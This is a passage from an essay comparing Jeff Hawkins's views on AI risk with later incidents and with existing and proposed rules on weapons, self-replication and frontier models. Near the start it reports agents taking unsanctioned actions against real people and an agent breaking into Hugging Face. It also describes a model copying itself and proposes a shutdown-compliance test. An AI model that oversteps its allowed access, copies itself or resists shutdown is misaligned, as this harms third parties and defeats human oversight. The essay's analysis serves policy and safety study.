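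The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a less contrived case. The Institute ran agents through a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Like the Hugging Face break-in, this supports Byrnes's claim that an ordinary task can lead a machine to use means nobody asked for. It does not show that the agents would have copied themselves or defied an order to stop, and the Institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

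A better test would give capable agents a variety of ordinary tasks and the means to copy themselves, without hinting that they should. Partway through, someone would change the task or announce a shutdown. If the agents always complied, and more capable agents were at least as reliable as weaker ones, Hawkins's trust in engineers would look justified. If some copied themselves to finish the original task, even after being plainly told not to, Byrnes would be right that this behaviour can arise without anyone designing it. Good behaviour would be harder to interpret than bad, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Researchers would also need records of how agents respond to the frequent shutdowns and changes of plan in ordinary use.

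## What Hawkins recommends, compared with existing and proposed rules

Hawkins wants people to go on building intelligent machines, within limits. He makes three recommendations in chapter 11 and adds two more on the Lex Fridman Podcast:

- Governments should not ban AI research. Hawkins thinks a ban would be difficult and possibly against our interests, because he expects great benefits from intelligent machines and suspects that humanity may need them to survive in the long run.
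- Countries should form enforceable international agreements on acceptable uses, "similar to how we treat chemical weapons". This is his answer to autonomous weapons, propaganda and political control.
- Societies should regulate applications that make money for someone but do a lot of harm. Fridman had suggested that profit would tempt companies to build machines that reproduce.
- Nobody should ever create a self-replicating system, the danger he fears most.
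- No machine should control a large share of the world's resources, just as no one person can launch a nuclear missile.

He offers no design for any of these, and doesn't explain who would inspect what or what would happen to a country that broke the rules. When Sima asked him about the risks again after ChatGPT came out, in *AI will not destroy humanity*, he named misinformation and warfare but proposed no rules. A book about the brain doesn't have to include these details, but his answer to misuse depends heavily on the rules being "enforceable".

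### The chemical weapons model

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its 193 member countries from developing, making, storing or using chemical weapons. A permanent body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, checks that they comply. Each member had to declare its stockpiles and weapons factories, and inspectors then verified their destruction. By 2023, members had destroyed all the declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes in total. Members also declare civilian plants that handle the most worrying chemicals, and inspectors visit some of these plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection at short notice.

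The convention suits Hawkins's thinking because it defines a weapon largely by its purpose, so chemistry itself remains legal. A town may buy chlorine to clean its water, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if an army means to gas people with it. Joining the convention doesn't guarantee compliance, though. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but the organisation's investigators later found good grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after that.

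Declarations and a standing organisation could carry over to AI fairly easily. In 2024 a group of scientists proposed an international body that would make countries adopt "model registration, disclosure, and tripwires", as Fortune (2024) reported. Tripwires are warning signs, chosen in advance, that trigger action. The EU already requires companies to notify the European Commission when they train a model with more than a set amount of computing power.

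Inspectors could also count hardware. A few manufacturers make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and the largest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city.

Software is a much worse fit. Destroyed sarin is gone, but a company that deletes a model can't prove that nobody kept a copy, which may fit on a portable drive. An inspector who found the model would also learn little about its use, since the same model could guide drones carrying medicine or bombs. Inspectors can learn mostly who is developing powerful AI from the things they can count, but Hawkins wants to control what people do with it.

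The biological weapons treaty may be a closer comparison, because germs, like software, can multiply from a tiny hidden sample. It has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectors. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The treaty lacks the enforcement Hawkins admires in the chemical weapons treaty, though he fears viruses and bacteria more than anything else in his chapter.

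### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have already tried something like his proposal on autonomous weapons, the misuse he finds scariest. Since 2014, they have discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Support for new rules is broad. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Halfway through the treaty's review conference in November 2026, campaigners counted 98 countries in favour of a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

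The conference still failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate one, so after twelve years governments have not started formal negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) expressed regret and renewed its call for binding rules.

Part of the trouble is that the convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block the rest. Willing countries could write their own treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and an agreement without the main military powers would do little about the swarms Hawkins describes.

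Chemical weapons were probably also easier to give up. Masks and protective suits had made gas much less useful against a prepared army, whereas jamming makes autonomous drones more attractive. Hawkins's comparison leaves out how much armies want the weapon.

### Self-replication and control of resources

Hawkins comes closest to other people's proposals when he says that nobody should build a self-replicating system. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) refers to international scientists' proposed red line against AI that improves itself without explicit human approval. Their statement, issued in Beijing in 2024, also covers AI that copies itself.

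In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. The signatories left the choice of limits to governments, but the organisers' examples include a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. That ban would allow Hawkins's cloned construction robots, because people decide to make each copy. With less than a month left before the deadline, governments have not reached an agreement.

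The closest binding text is the EU's AI Act, whose preamble includes models that copy themselves among the risks of the most capable general-purpose AI. The 2025 code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists self-replication among the capabilities to consider when assessing risk. It also makes loss of control one of four risks they must always assess. Neither document bans models that can copy themselves, but companies have to study the danger and reduce it to a level they can justify.

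Hawkins's rule is stricter than this but vaguer. In the tests by Air and colleagues, a fairly small model that anyone can download made a chain of copies after one instruction. If "self-replicating system" means any system with that ability, people have already created one and can't recall it. If it means only a system that copies itself unasked, the rule would permit a model that copies itself whenever a criminal tells it to. Anyone drafting a law would have to choose a definition, and I suspect most would want to cover both kinds of system.

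The closest counterpart on control of resources is a November 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement isn't a treaty and doesn't provide for inspections. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems also call for human oversight of AI that helps run critical infrastructure. No major law limits how much a machine or its copies may control in total.

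A missile crew's two officers are a useful check on each other because they are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Two copies of one AI model could easily make the same mistake at once, so a rule for AI would have to require people, or at least very different systems, to do the checking.

### Rules for uses and rules for developers

The EU regulates some uses of AI much as Hawkins would. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned several practices, including harmful manipulation and social scoring, regardless of who might profit from them. But it exempts military systems, so it doesn't address his main worry.

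Newer American laws, such as those passed in California, New York and Illinois, mostly give the companies that develop the most advanced models duties that apply before anyone misuses a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

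| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
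| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill in Congress | The least prescriptive of the three federal proposals, with no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended actions by models, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

These rules cover the kind of misuse Hawkins accepts as a risk, along with other dangers. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon. It also includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, if the result could be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Hawkins considers this second case very improbable.

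The scientists' letter of October 2026 is further from his position. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), signatories from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for a global body to oversee how developers contain models capable of cyberattacks. Developers would at first keep such models off external networks, under independent oversight, and the body would maintain a registry of serious incidents. The letter followed a White House accord in which six companies promised voluntary safety measures, with no formal means of enforcement.

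Some people who didn't sign hold views similar to Hawkins's. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks, according to Reuters. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, thinks the AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

But even someone who agrees with LeCun has a reason to regulate developers, because containment standards are meant to address engineering failures. A rule about uses works best when somebody has chosen to do harm, and nobody at OpenAI wanted its agent to break into Hugging Face. A well-isolated test could have prevented the break-in, while a law against hacking might punish someone only afterwards.

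Rules on developers are much weaker once a model is free to download, since users can remove its safeguards and run it in private. Governments may then have to rely mostly on rules about how models are used, like those Hawkins favours.

### Is there plenty of time?

At the end of chapter 11, Hawkins writes that people have "plenty of time to sort through the risks and rewards" if they begin at once. He argues that learning about the world usually means acting in it, so a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person can't build a telescope or practise flying a helicopter a million times faster. He makes an exception for fields such as mathematics.

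Programming is another exception, because a program either runs or fails, and a machine can try again within seconds. In the summer of 2021, OpenAI's new programming model, Codex, solved about 29% of a set of short exercises on its first attempt. Five years later, an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems. Progress looks slower in laboratory biology, where someone has to handle real materials, judging by the 2025 trial with novices. Hawkins has identified a real limit on the speed of progress, but it is weakest in software, where self-copying is also easiest.

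Governments have moved more slowly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the month after Hawkins's book came out. The first draft had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators added them before the Act passed. The duties for these models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee in Congress but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Most measures in the SAFE AI draft would take effect 18 months after it became law. Treaties can take longer. The chemical weapons treaty took effect 17 years after negotiators set up their first working group in 1980. At that pace, a treaty effort begun in 2021 would take until 2038.

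Hinton thinks people have only "a couple of years to adapt", according to Constantin (2026) in *We’re creating alien beings*. Hawkins could answer this forecast by saying that the machines he calls truly intelligent are still far off. He also said there was time if people started at once, but most governments didn't. Systems he dismisses as pattern matching already raise the questions about weapons and self-copying, which need answers whether or not those systems are intelligent in his sense. Five years have been enough to pass some national and European laws, but not to reach the international agreements that he called our best option.

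### For and against a ban

Hawkins has a decent case against banning AI research. To enforce a ban, a government would have to watch many laboratories and computers, and a ban in one country could move the work to another. It would also delay benefits that he takes seriously, including help with understanding AI's risks.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, warned in an interview with Robert Wiblin that regulating too early could commit governments to the wrong problem, tools and institutions. The first draft of the AI Act partly supports his argument. Ball opposed a California bill in 2024 but backed SB 53 a year later, after new reasoning models had impressed him, so he objects to premature rules rather than to regulation itself.

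The weakness in Hawkins's case is that he considers only a ban on AI research and development as a whole, which few of his opponents want. The pause letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 asks for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. Hinton and Bengio signed, but no leader of an AI company had done so that month, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

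A narrow ban of this kind is compatible with Hawkins's own model, the chemical weapons treaty, which forbids developing certain weapons and leaves the rest of chemistry alone. His rule against self-replicating systems would likewise forbid one kind of machine. A limit on very large training runs might even be easier to verify than a limit on uses, because inspectors can count chips, but it would need frequent revision as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

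Hinton urges caution because "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance", as Constantin quotes him. This will not persuade Hawkins, who doesn't expect machines to try to take over. People who are less sure could also prepare to slow AI development without slowing it yet. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies asked in July 2026 for an international framework that could slow development if the risks outpace human oversight. *Import AI 456* (Clark, 2026) describes a similar proposal, "radical optionality", under which governments would invest now in tools they might need in a crisis.

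Hawkins's objections apply less strongly to giving governments the power to halt AI development, since research would continue unless they used it. If he is right, governments will have spent some money on powers they never use. However, a government with this power could also use it against its rivals, and political control is one of the misuses Hawkins warns about.
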